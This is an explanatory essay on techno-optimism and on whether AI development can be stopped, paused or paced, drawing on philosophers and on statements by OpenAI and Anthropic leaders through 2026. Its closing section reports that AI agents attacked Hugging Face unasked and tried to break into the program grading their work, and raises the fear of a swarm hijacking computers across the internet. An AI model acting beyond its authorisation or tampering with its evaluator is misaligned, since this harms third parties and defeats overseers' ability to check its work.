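# Is there a real alternative to continued AI development? Techno-optimism and the case for stopping or slowing

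## What does it mean to say that AI development has no alternative?

Techno-optimism is the belief that technology makes the world better on balance, or will if people make the right choices. Among people who build artificial intelligence (AI), it often comes with a narrower outlook, the forward-only view, which holds that the only open questions are how to develop AI and how fast, not whether to. People who hold this view argue that someone will build AI anyway, that nobody can stop it, and that the world needs it to solve its problems. Opponents answer that governments and companies could stop or slow the work, and that the dangers give them good reason to. The argument became much more public in September 2026. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, fear of AI rose sharply that month after AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) did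 things their handlers had not intended. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, then called for rules to slow the training of new models.

### Techno-optimism

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher tries to make a loose label precise enough to argue about. He defines techno-optimism as the stance that "technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad". This requires more than improvement. Danaher imagines a future that is just like a bad present except that everybody gets an extra ice cream each week, which would be better but no ground for optimism. In a discussion note on the paper, Peter Königs explains that Danaher's view adds to the ordinary view that technology makes the world better the claim that it also makes the world good.

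Danaher then grades the stance by how far the good prevails, how sure the optimist is that it will, and how much technology contributes. A strong techno-optimist thinks that the good will certainly prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. A weak one thinks it possible that the good will prevail by a small margin, with technology important but not decisive. People can hold a strong view on one of these points and a weaker view on another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called techno-optimism "the only good solution to our current problems" in a tweet that an interviewer quotes in the Mercatus Center's *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*. He was treating technology, or at least optimism about it, as necessary, without saying how likely success was. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are not defensible, but that a modest form that rests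 on human agency may be.

Danaher takes techno-optimism to be about technology as a whole, meaning everything a society invents and produces, because optimism about a single technology, such as the mobile phone or gene editing, is a much less interesting position. A person can therefore be a techno-optimist in this sense and still think a particular technology is a bad idea. General optimism doesn't settle the case of AI without a further argument that AI is like other technologies.

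Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, distinguishes two kinds of optimism in The Roots of Progress' *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*. Descriptive optimism is the expectation that things will turn out well. Applied to technology, it is a forecast that evidence can count against. Prescriptive optimism is a commitment to make things turn out well. In an interview, Lux Capital's *Industrial Literacy and the Fate of American Progress*, Crawford describes it as a belief in people's ability to solve problems, including those that progress causes, and he warns against a complacent optimism that ignores risks and costs. Descriptive optimism lends some support to the forward-only view, since if the trend is good there is little reason to interrupt it. Prescriptive optimism lends much less, because a prescriptive optimist could support a pause in AI development as part of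 making the technology go well.

### Three claims that travel together

"There is no alternative" can mean at least three things. The inevitability claim is a prediction that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. The infeasibility claim is that governments and companies could not agree on a stop, or could not enforce one, even if they wanted to. The undesirability claim is a value judgement that a stop would do more harm than good, even if it were possible. Speakers seldom separate these claims, probably because all three lead to the same practical advice, but a person can hold any one of them and reject the others.

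One version of the claim is that advanced AI is inevitable, meaning that somebody will eventually build it. Anthropic appeals to this idea in explaining why it exists. In a passage reprinted by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, it calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in human history, but reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have cautious developers in front. Someone who wished that AI had never been possible could accept all of this reasoning. The prediction also doesn't require a stop to be infeasible, because it has no date. Someone could believe that a treaty could hold for twenty years and would be worth having, and still expect advanced AI to be built eventually as computing gets cheaper.

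Some people think that stopping AI development is infeasible but not undesirable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Being Against Handoverism*, told a reporter that some of the people creating AI want an external force to stop them but feel they cannot stop on their own. This is a narrower claim than that stopping is infeasible, because a government could still stop all the builders even if none can stop alone. People can also mistake difficulty for impossibility. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), an expert suggests that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, but negotiators did conclude those treaties. Finally, a person who thinks that no treaty would hold need not think AI inevitable, since the money could run out or the methods could reach a limit.

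OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, illustrates the view that the alternatives are undesirable. They say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the statement also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. If they all made it, and superintelligence could not be built without surrendering that control, none of them would build it. The statement therefore bases its case for continuing on AI's value and leaves refusal open as a choice.

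The claim that AI is inevitable can even conflict with the claim that stopping it would be harmful. If AI is coming whatever anyone decides, a stop isn't possible, and there is no point in showing how harmful one would be. Anyone who argues at length that a stop would lead to deaths is treating it as something people might actually do.

Refuting one claim also does not refute the others. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies the prediction: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He argues that regulation shapes what markets reward, so different rules would produce different technology. A reader could agree with this and still doubt that a halt is enforceable or desirable.

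### The basic AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies create these models through training, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The longest and most expensive stage of training is pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that in this stage the model learns from a large body of data and acquires its basic abilities. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user types in a question. The distinction matters because a pause could halt training without halting inference.

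Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Altman and Brockman write of it as something still ahead.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable AI systems, with varying degrees of human involvement. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which models build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that a partial loop, in which AI systems help to develop their successors, is already emerging across the industry, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

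### The ladder of options

Between building AI at full speed and never building it lie several other policies. The table runs from the strictest to the loosest.

| Option | What would stop | What would go on |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent abstention | Development of AI, or of one class of it, with no date for resuming | Everything outside the class, including the use of existing models |
| Ban until conditions are met | The same work, until developers show what the law requires (proof of safety, for example) | Work outside the ban, and research aimed at meeting the conditions |
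| Temporary pause | Usually the training of models above a set level, until a date | Inference on existing models, and smaller-scale research |
| Pacing | Each further step in capability, until a waiting period ends or a safety test succeeds | Development itself, at a deliberately limited speed |
| Changing the order or kind of AI | Selected lines of work, or their priority | Protective and less dangerous systems, perhaps faster than before |
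| Unrestricted development | Nothing | Everything, at whatever speed developers choose and can pay for |

Abstention, the strictest option, can apply to one class of AI systems rather than to all AI. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a bill from US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The ban would not cover the chatbots and medical software that people already use, unless the drafters set the threshold for superintelligence very low.

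People use "pause" for any temporary stop in AI training, whether it ends on a set date or once certain conditions are met, so a conditional ban also counts as a pause. But if nobody can show that the conditions have been met, a conditional ban stays in place, possibly forever, whereas a pause with a set end date expires and training resumes.

Proposals for time-limited pauses vary widely. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a stop of perhaps ten years. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips suited only to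 inference. Existing models would keep answering questions during the stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for pacing, which means that companies improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. He expects that progress "will still seem fast". One mechanism is a checkpoint, where a model that reaches a certain level of capability goes no further until its developer has evidence of particular safety properties. Another is a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. Checkpoints somewhat blur the distinction between pacing and a ban, because pacing becomes a conditional ban if the evidence never comes. But developers may keep working until they reach a checkpoint, whereas a ban would stop them now.

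Differential technological development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. It does not require less AI in total. According to the Chinese edition of the UA.News round-up, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, Anthropic applies the idea on a small scale by not using a new frontier model for research meant to raise capabilities in the first 14 days after training it. Work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend) may use the model from the start. Fourteen days is a short head start, but the principle would be the same with a longer one. A society could also favour a different kind of AI, such as specialised tools for chemistry or medicine, over general systems that act on their own. It could easily combine either policy with pacing or a pause, so the ladder is a simplification here too.

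Many disputes come from treating the choice as one between continuing and stopping, when there are options in between. One objection to stopping AI is that the world would lose its medical benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a permanent end to development would be a terrible loss. Under the ten-year proposal, doctors and researchers would keep the models they have and lose only what better models would have added in that decade. That may still be a great deal, but one can try to estimate it and weigh it against the risk. The objection is weaker still against a six-month pause. Someone who wants a ban makes the same mistake by treating every weaker measure as no measure at all. A checkpoint at which a regulator can refuse to let development proceed is quite different from unrestricted development, even if it is not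 enough to address the risk.

### The debate in early December 2026

By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured limits and opposed a general stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Within hours, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. There was little agreement beyond that. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, denied that the industry needed to slow down, and President Trump had met the September calls with scepticism, as UA.News reported. From the other side, thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei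 asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Casar responded to Amodei's essay the night it appeared by promoting his and Sanders's bill for an outright ban.

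## How does the argument that AI cannot be stopped work?

In everyday speech the argument takes one sentence: if we don't build it, somebody else will. That sentence leaves out most of the reasoning. Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. If a technology is possible and valuable enough, somebody will build it.
2. Many companies and countries are able to build advanced AI.
3. Each of them gains by building it before the others do.
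4. So if one of them refuses, another will build it, and the refusal changes nothing.
5. So refusal is not a real option.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the world, and steps 4 and 5 are inferences from them. The argument goes wrong mainly because people read "somebody will build it" as "somebody will build it soon", and because they assume that all developers together cannot do what one developer cannot do alone.

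### If it is possible and valuable, somebody will build it

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of this idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A capability here is something that technology lets people do, rather than a particular machine, so inventors may reach it by more than one route.

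Bostrom argues that research in other areas keeps improving instruments and general understanding until even a tiny effort is enough to develop a neglected capability. If governments stopped all work on frontier models tomorrow but left the rest of science alone, chips would probably keep getting cheaper, neuroscientists would keep learning how brains work, and after some decades a small group might manage what takes a giant company today. Bostrom's condition would still hold after a halt to AI alone, because it concerns science and technology as a whole.

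Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult for people ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continues. A permanent refusal to build advanced AI would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a refusal is impossible would be circular. Bostrom's point about effort does count against a permanent refusal, though, because if the work gets easier every decade, more and more people could break the refusal.

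Even if the conjecture is true, we can't infer from it when AI will arrive or what will arrive before it. Bostrom acknowledges that people may get some capabilities sooner by funding one line of research over another. He adds that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the laws in place at the time, and that people may never use a capability they obtain. His view also allows for a re-run of history in which the Industrial Revolution came at a different time, or never came.

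The conjecture therefore doesn't support inferring that advanced AI must come now from the claim that it will come eventually. Similarly, the fact that everyone eventually dies is not an argument against medicine. A treaty that delayed advanced AI by thirty years would give researchers thirty more years to work on safety, and the AI that was eventually built might be of a different kind.

### Can history supply a date?

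Anyone who says "soon" needs a theory of how fast technology moves. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace a long line of such theories back to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that the curve would be close to vertical by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that a technological singularity was inevitable, meaning a point past which progress is too fast for human affairs to go on as before. He was more certain that it would happen than of how it would. Ten years later he added the social reason that, with so much to gain, people would stop at nothing to be first. This reason, step 3 of the argument, has accompanied step 1 ever since.

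The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the singularity in the mid-2040s because he believes technological progress as a whole will stay exponential. He concedes that growth in any single technology levels off in an S-curve, but holds that the next technology then takes over with a steeper curve.

Fisher and Severini call people who think AI will change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil treat the change as certain, while weak ones such as Bostrom treat it as likely. Weak skeptics offer rival long-range forecasts. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts, or think that near-term ones deserve more attention. Fisher and Severini say that three questions divide the camps and that technical knowledge alone can't answer any of them.

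One question is whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether people could recognise it. Some philosophers of mind think that intelligence can only come from biological evolution. This matters less to whether AI can be stopped than it may seem, because people would try to build a system that could do most office work or design a weapon whether or not a philosopher would call it intelligent.

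Forecasters also differ in how far back and how far ahead they look. Kurzweil's curve starts at the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu limits his forecast of AI's effects to ten years. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts in a later book, but Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of the people asked replied to one of these surveys. About two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who already took the subject seriously were surely more likely to answer.

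The last question is whether progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down. Fisher and Severini say this depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks come faster. If innovations do, each discovery makes the next one easier and growth explodes. Otherwise, each advance takes more work than the one before. They cite economists who estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years, which is evidence against an explosion. Skeptics' forecasts have done no better, however. In 2005 Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. Falling returns to human research would also matter less if AI did more of the research, and Amodei claims that AI systems already help to develop their successors.

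A person can be sure that transformative AI is near only if they are sure of the transformationalist answer to all three questions, and Fisher and Severini think that this requires something closer to faith than to science. They accept that the weaker, probabilistic position is defensible. That position may be enough for the argument that AI cannot be stopped, because a company that sees, say, a one-in-three chance of a rival building transformative AI within a few years already has a reason to hurry.

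### Many companies and countries can build it

An exchange in 2000 between Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, centred on the number of possible builders. Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired that year, dealt with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, from materials that had to be mined and refined, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and anybody could copy the ideas. Joy feared an arms race over these technologies because such a race is very hard to end once it starts.

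Joy concluded that people could stop, though his reasoning so far could also open an argument that nobody can. He rejected escape into space, and he rejected defensive shields because they would come too late and be as dangerous as the threat. His "only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged him. He thought verifying compliance would be difficult but not impossible. It would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists willing to risk their careers by reporting violations.

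Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he had helped to bring them to Joy's attention, but he rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology is the inevitable result of a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, and that many separate projects pursue it, so there is no central effort to stop. Giving up technological progress, he wrote, would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise, and that it would mean telling millions of cancer patients that research into their treatment was over.

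These are different kinds of argument. The appeal to cancer patients is about whether a ban is desirable, and it would have the same force if a ban were easy to enforce. The warning about economic suicide depends on what other countries do. A country that gives up a technology alone may fall behind its rivals, but if they give it up too, they all lose the benefits and none falls behind. The point about the underground is the one that supports step 2, and it is strongest where the work is cheap and easy to hide, as it might be in a college biology laboratory.

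Kurzweil also accepted some limits on development, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. One example he gave was a guideline against building physical devices that can replicate themselves in the natural environment. He wrote that he and Joy differed about "granularity", meaning how broad a field people could and should give up. A letter in Wired that makes the same case in nearly the same words adds that fine-grained relinquishment would give people more time to develop defences. This argument for delay makes sense only if people have some control over timing.

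Max More's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, is much blunter. More asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies when the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and forced relinquishment a dystopia.

For now, frontier AI models can't be built in a college laboratory, because training them takes too much computation. The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven big American technology companies and a handful of other corporations control leading AI research, while the Chinese state puts vast resources into a parallel effort. With so few actors, More's question is easier to answer than it was for nanotechnology. The list may grow, and whether outsiders could check what these companies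 do is a separate problem. But anyone who says "many actors" should say how many, because the number determines how large an agreement would have to be.

### Whoever goes first gains

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has given the best account of why rivals would feel compelled to build AI. As an academic, he worked on technological determinism, the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. He published a typology of the subject in 2015 and revisited some of it in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

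Dafoe treats technological determinism as a family of claims. Some older writers described technology as a force with a will of its own; Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve. A far milder claim, which Dafoe calls technological politics, is that people pursue political goals through design. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, helped cavalry reach riots quickly. Another claim, technological momentum, is that systems already in place are hard to change. Once Americans had built spread-out cities, they found it hard to do without cars. Neither technological politics nor momentum makes AI unstoppable. The first implies that people have choices about design, and the second, if anything, is a reason to make those choices early, before much of the economy depends on the technology.

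Dafoe proposes a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. Any group is free to ignore a new technology until another group uses it to gain a military or economic advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose their resources to the group that did. After enough rounds only adopters remain, even if most people would have preferred that nobody had started. Historians who criticise determinism often say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it; Jedlička cites Roland's *War and Technology* for this view. Dafoe accepts the image but replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

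The mechanism works whether or not the technology makes life better. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, after which the typical person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time. So someone who believes in this kind of determinism has no particular reason to be a techno-optimist.

Political science offers some support for the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition among states affects how willing leaders are to speed up adoption. If they are right, the pressure to adopt rises and falls with rivalry between states, so diplomacy could in principle reduce it.

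Dafoe's mechanism has limits as an argument about AI. It favours technologies that give their users an advantage, and a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control might give them none. The pressure to build it would then come from a mistaken belief in that advantage, though such a belief can drive a race just as well until the mistake is discovered. The mechanism is also a better guide to long periods and many competing groups than to what a few people will decide next year. Dafoe thinks that scholars who study the details of single inventions, and find that nothing about the bicycle was inevitable, have missed the large patterns. But in the same interview he says that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of key individuals at pivotal moments, and gives this as a reason he joined DeepMind. If he is right on both counts, it is hard to say in advance whether a decision about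 AI in the next few years will follow the large patterns or depend on the individuals involved.

### What one developer cannot do and what all of them could

If all three premises hold, several companies can build advanced AI and each expects to gain by going first, so if one drops out, the others carry on. Step 4 is then roughly true, though "changes nothing" is too strong. If the leading company stopped, the companies that learn from its work might slow down too, and a refusal to build can also make an agreement easier to reach. According to Joy, the United States gave up biological weapons on its own and without preconditions, and the international convention came later.

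Step 5 doesn't follow from this. A declining fish stock won't recover if only one boat stays in harbour, because the others will catch what it leaves, but it can recover if they all stay. The argument about AI likewise describes what happens when one developer refuses and the rest do as they please, which doesn't show that the rest have no choice. Step 5 also confuses having a choice that makes no difference with having no choice. An engineer who believes that AI is too dangerous to build can still resign, even if someone else soon takes the job.

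A defender can reply that "all developers together" cannot decide anything, because there are only particular companies and governments, each in the position that step 4 describes. This is a serious reply, and it is what More meant, but it needs the further premise that the parties could not reach an agreement, could not detect cheating, or could not punish it. Supporting that premise takes evidence about inspections, chips and diplomacy. Working through the payoffs of such a game with numbers shows when cooperation can hold, and the history of technologies that countries have given up shows whether it ever has. An agreement would need to include only those who could build frontier AI, plus some way of dealing with newcomers.

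### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Step 3 depends on what each developer expects the others to do, so a belief that AI development is inevitable can help make it so. Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run. Customers come to believe that a sound bank is about to fail, and the belief becomes true when they all withdraw their money.

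With AI, the process might begin when the head of a company becomes convinced that a rival will build superintelligence whatever happens. Waiting now looks pointless, so the company hires faster and buys more chips, which the rival takes as proof that the race is on. Investors fund both companies because they believe the technology is coming anyway, and legislators decide that rules would only hand the lead to another country. Each acts sensibly given what they believe, but together they create the race they thought was inevitable. Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. They hope that acknowledging how uncertain these forecasts are would give governments and companies some room to act.

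The argument that a technology is coming regardless is also politically harmful, because it implies that voters have nothing to decide. Dotson (2015) examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable, and notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism.

Dafoe has heard this criticism applied to AI, and he has a fair answer. People who want to change history need an accurate picture of what they can change, he says, or they will waste their effort on changes that the system will cancel out. Telling campaigners that nothing is inevitable doesn't help them if competition really will defeat them.

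The bank run is also an imperfect comparison. Depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail, but belief can't produce a technology that is physically impossible or far beyond current science. It can only speed up a race and keep rivals from negotiating. It may not even be the main cause of the race, because companies would compete for the profits of AI without any theory of history. Fisher and Severini argue from the logic of competition and don't measure how much the belief has changed what companies do. Jedlička's main thesis, by contrast, is that anticipating powerful AI may itself cause social upheaval, including organised resistance that slows or diverts its development. The public alarm of September 2026, and the calls for slower training that followed, fit that pattern at least as well as they fit the bank run.

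### The argument that survives

With its mistakes removed, the argument starts from the claims that advanced AI is probably possible and that several companies and governments believe it would give them a great advantage. Without a binding agreement, each has reason to fear that it will lose more than it gains by holding back. So a single developer that refuses to build AI will probably delay it only a little. If computing also keeps getting cheaper and know-how easier to acquire, more and more groups will be able to build it. Any agreement will then have to cover more of them every decade or become steadily stricter about chips and research, and it may eventually fail.

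This is still a strong argument. It gives a worried company good reason to doubt that closing its own laboratory would do much, and it gives supporters of a permanent ban a problem that gets worse with time. But its conclusion applies only if the developers who matter don't reach an agreement. It doesn't establish whether they could reach one or how long it would last, and even an agreement that failed after thirty years would have delayed AI development for that long.

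## What have AI leaders said about stopping?

The people who run AI companies rarely set out this argument step by step. They make parts of it in interviews, posts and essays, usually with a claim about how much good AI will do. Altman and Amodei have said the most about it. Both called for slower progress in 2026, but at the end of November they still wanted development to continue.

### Altman before and after ChatGPT

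In 2019, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told the reporter Cade Metz, "Technology happens because it is possible." Metz (2023) published the remark in the New York Times article *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*. Altman was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the atomic bomb and believed that scientific progress had made the bomb inevitable.

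This is the inevitability claim in its simplest form. Altman gives no date and doesn't say whether the result will be good. His claim is bolder than Bostrom's conjecture, which applies only as long as research continues. Taken literally, it is false, because people leave many possible things unbuilt for lack of money or interest. Altman presumably meant technologies as powerful as the bomb, but the bomb is an awkward example, since a government had to decide to build it and pay for an enormous wartime project. A critic in the newsletter Obsolete calls the remark a Silicon Valley mantra and answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices. But one sentence over dinner is weak evidence that he holds a general theory of history, and Altman later gave fuller reasons.

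Altman's post calling techno-optimism "the only good solution to our current problems" is harder to date, but he had written it by 4 February 2023, when HOLO's *Tech Entrepreneur Anil Dash Takes Down OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Techno-Optimism* (2023) records a reply. Macon-Cooney and Asanache's *The Future Of* quotes more of the post, including Altman's complaint that "expressing optimism about the future has become a radical act".

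The post mentions neither AI nor stopping, so it makes none of the three claims directly. It comes closest to the claim that stopping is undesirable, because if technology is the only good way to solve present problems, giving up a large part of it would leave those problems unsolved.

Anil Dash, a technology entrepreneur and writer, objected to the idea that critics are pessimists, replying that "being critical of extractive and exploitative technology is optimism." He thought it optimistic to say that new technology shouldn't come at the expense of vulnerable people, and he called those who treat criticism as hostility to technology the real cynics. His point was that people can oppose a particular use of technology because they believe something better is possible, which is close to what Crawford calls prescriptive optimism. Dash did not argue for a stop or deny that technology solves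 problems.

According to Macon-Cooney and Asanache, other critics said that Altman's post ignored history, that capitalism was the root of the problems, or that Altman, as the head of a technology company, was serving his own interests. Macon-Cooney and Asanache sided with Altman but did not think technology was enough, adding that societies would also have to remake their institutions.

### OpenAI's reasons in 2023

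*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in early 2023, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever", and gave AGI's great potential benefits as the reason for both claims.

AI's great benefits make a permanent stop undesirable because people would lose them, but they make it infeasible only if people can't resist pursuing them. That is a claim about human behaviour and needs its own evidence.

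OpenAI rejected abstaining "forever", which left room for many lesser restrictions. In the same document, it suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. It also said that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", and asked for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. OpenAI was therefore describing what people now call pacing more than three years before Altman endorsed it by that name.

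Elon Musk signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months. Altman and Amodei did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei has since written that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

On 22 May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then a leading scientist at the company, gave a fuller account in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They asked why they were building the technology at all, given the risks, and offered two reasons. The first was that it would lead to a much better world. The second was that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". They supported this with four points:

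- The benefits are tremendous.
- Building superintelligence gets cheaper every year.
- The number of developers is growing rapidly.
- Superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on".

They concluded that a stop would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

Most of this is the infeasibility claim, supported by reasons about costs and the number of developers. People can check both, and a government could try to change either. The last point, that superintelligence is part of the path, repeats the inevitability claim without giving a reason to believe it.

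The same document proposes that leading developers agree to limit growth in AI capability "to a certain rate per year". It also suggests an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect the most powerful systems and enforce restrictions. It says that tracking computing power and energy use gives some hope that this could work. The proposal is in tension with the document's warning about surveillance, because an authority able to enforce a low rate of growth would need much of the information required to enforce a complete stop. Enforcing a stop differs only in degree from enforcing a limit, though a stop might be harder to maintain because developers would have more to gain by cheating.

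### One week in October 2023

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, cofounder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the most aggressive case for going ahead in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) declared that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that could have been prevented by AI that was never built "a form of murder". He said AI could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

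Andreessen makes the strongest version of the undesirability claim, since he condemns slowing down as well as stopping. But he counts only the lives that AI might save. Someone who expects careless development to kill people could use the same reasoning to call haste a form of murder. Choosing between these positions requires estimating how many lives AI would save and how many people careless development would kill, and Andreessen estimates neither in the manifesto.

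Andreessen also doesn't consistently treat AI as inevitable. He writes that markets and innovation form a machine that never stops. Yet he says AI can save lives "if we let it", and he asks for "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which would be unnecessary if nothing could hold technology back. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission and may do the same to fusion. So he thinks a rich society has already refused a valuable technology, and he is angry because he thinks it could happen again.

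Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, went further and plainly claimed that technological and economic progress is inevitable. Their manifesto, which Obsolete quotes, says, "This engine cannot be stopped." Andreessen shares much of the movement's vocabulary, including the idea of a machine made of technology and capital, but his manifesto reads more like a call to keep that progress going.

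At a Wall Street Journal conference the next day, Altman said that AGI would help people "solve all sorts of problems" (Jones, 2023, *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*). He predicted that in ten years people would ask, "How can we say we didn't want this?" The same week, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who cofounded the research team Google Brain, said that people who wanted AI stopped were mistaken, because AI is "not the problem but the solution".

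Altman and Ng were both making the undesirability claim. Altman predicted what people will come to think, and his prediction could come true even if the risks were worth worrying about, because people who come through a dangerous decade tend to be glad of what they gained. Ng assumed that AI must be either the problem or the solution, but a technology can be both, as cars are.

Jones noticed that Altman often agreed with Andreessen in substance but caused much less outcry, which she attributed partly to tone. She also quoted Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and frequent critic of the industry who, like Dash, refused to give up the term "techno-optimist" to the other side. Marcus replied to the manifesto, "I am a techno-optimist, too." He thought that people had to recognise the risks and work on them to reach the good outcomes.

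### Promises and warnings, 2024 to January 2026

In his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away and that he was confident people would get there. He was predicting success, which is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could prevent it. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published the same year, described how AI could transform the world for the better. In 2026 he restated hopes he had often written about, that AI could cure diseases, speed up economic growth, create abundance and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". The claim that stopping is undesirable relies heavily on such hopes, because the more AI could do, the more people would lose by stopping.

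Amodei followed it in January 2026 with "The Adolescence of Technology", a 38-page essay about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes him as saying that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that AI is such a rich prize, worth trillions of dollars a year, that civilisation will find it very hard "to impose any restraints on it at all".

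The first statement is the inevitability claim and the second is a cautious form of the infeasibility claim. Neither is a claim that stopping would be bad. Amodei calls the difficulty of restraint "the trap", which suggests he would like restraint to be easier. He also wrote that continued exponential progress was "not certain", so he was surer that the passage would come than when it would come. According to Axios, he was optimistic about getting through the passage only if governments and AI leaders took the threats more seriously and spoke about them candidly.

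### The call to slow down

Eight months later, on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In addition, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

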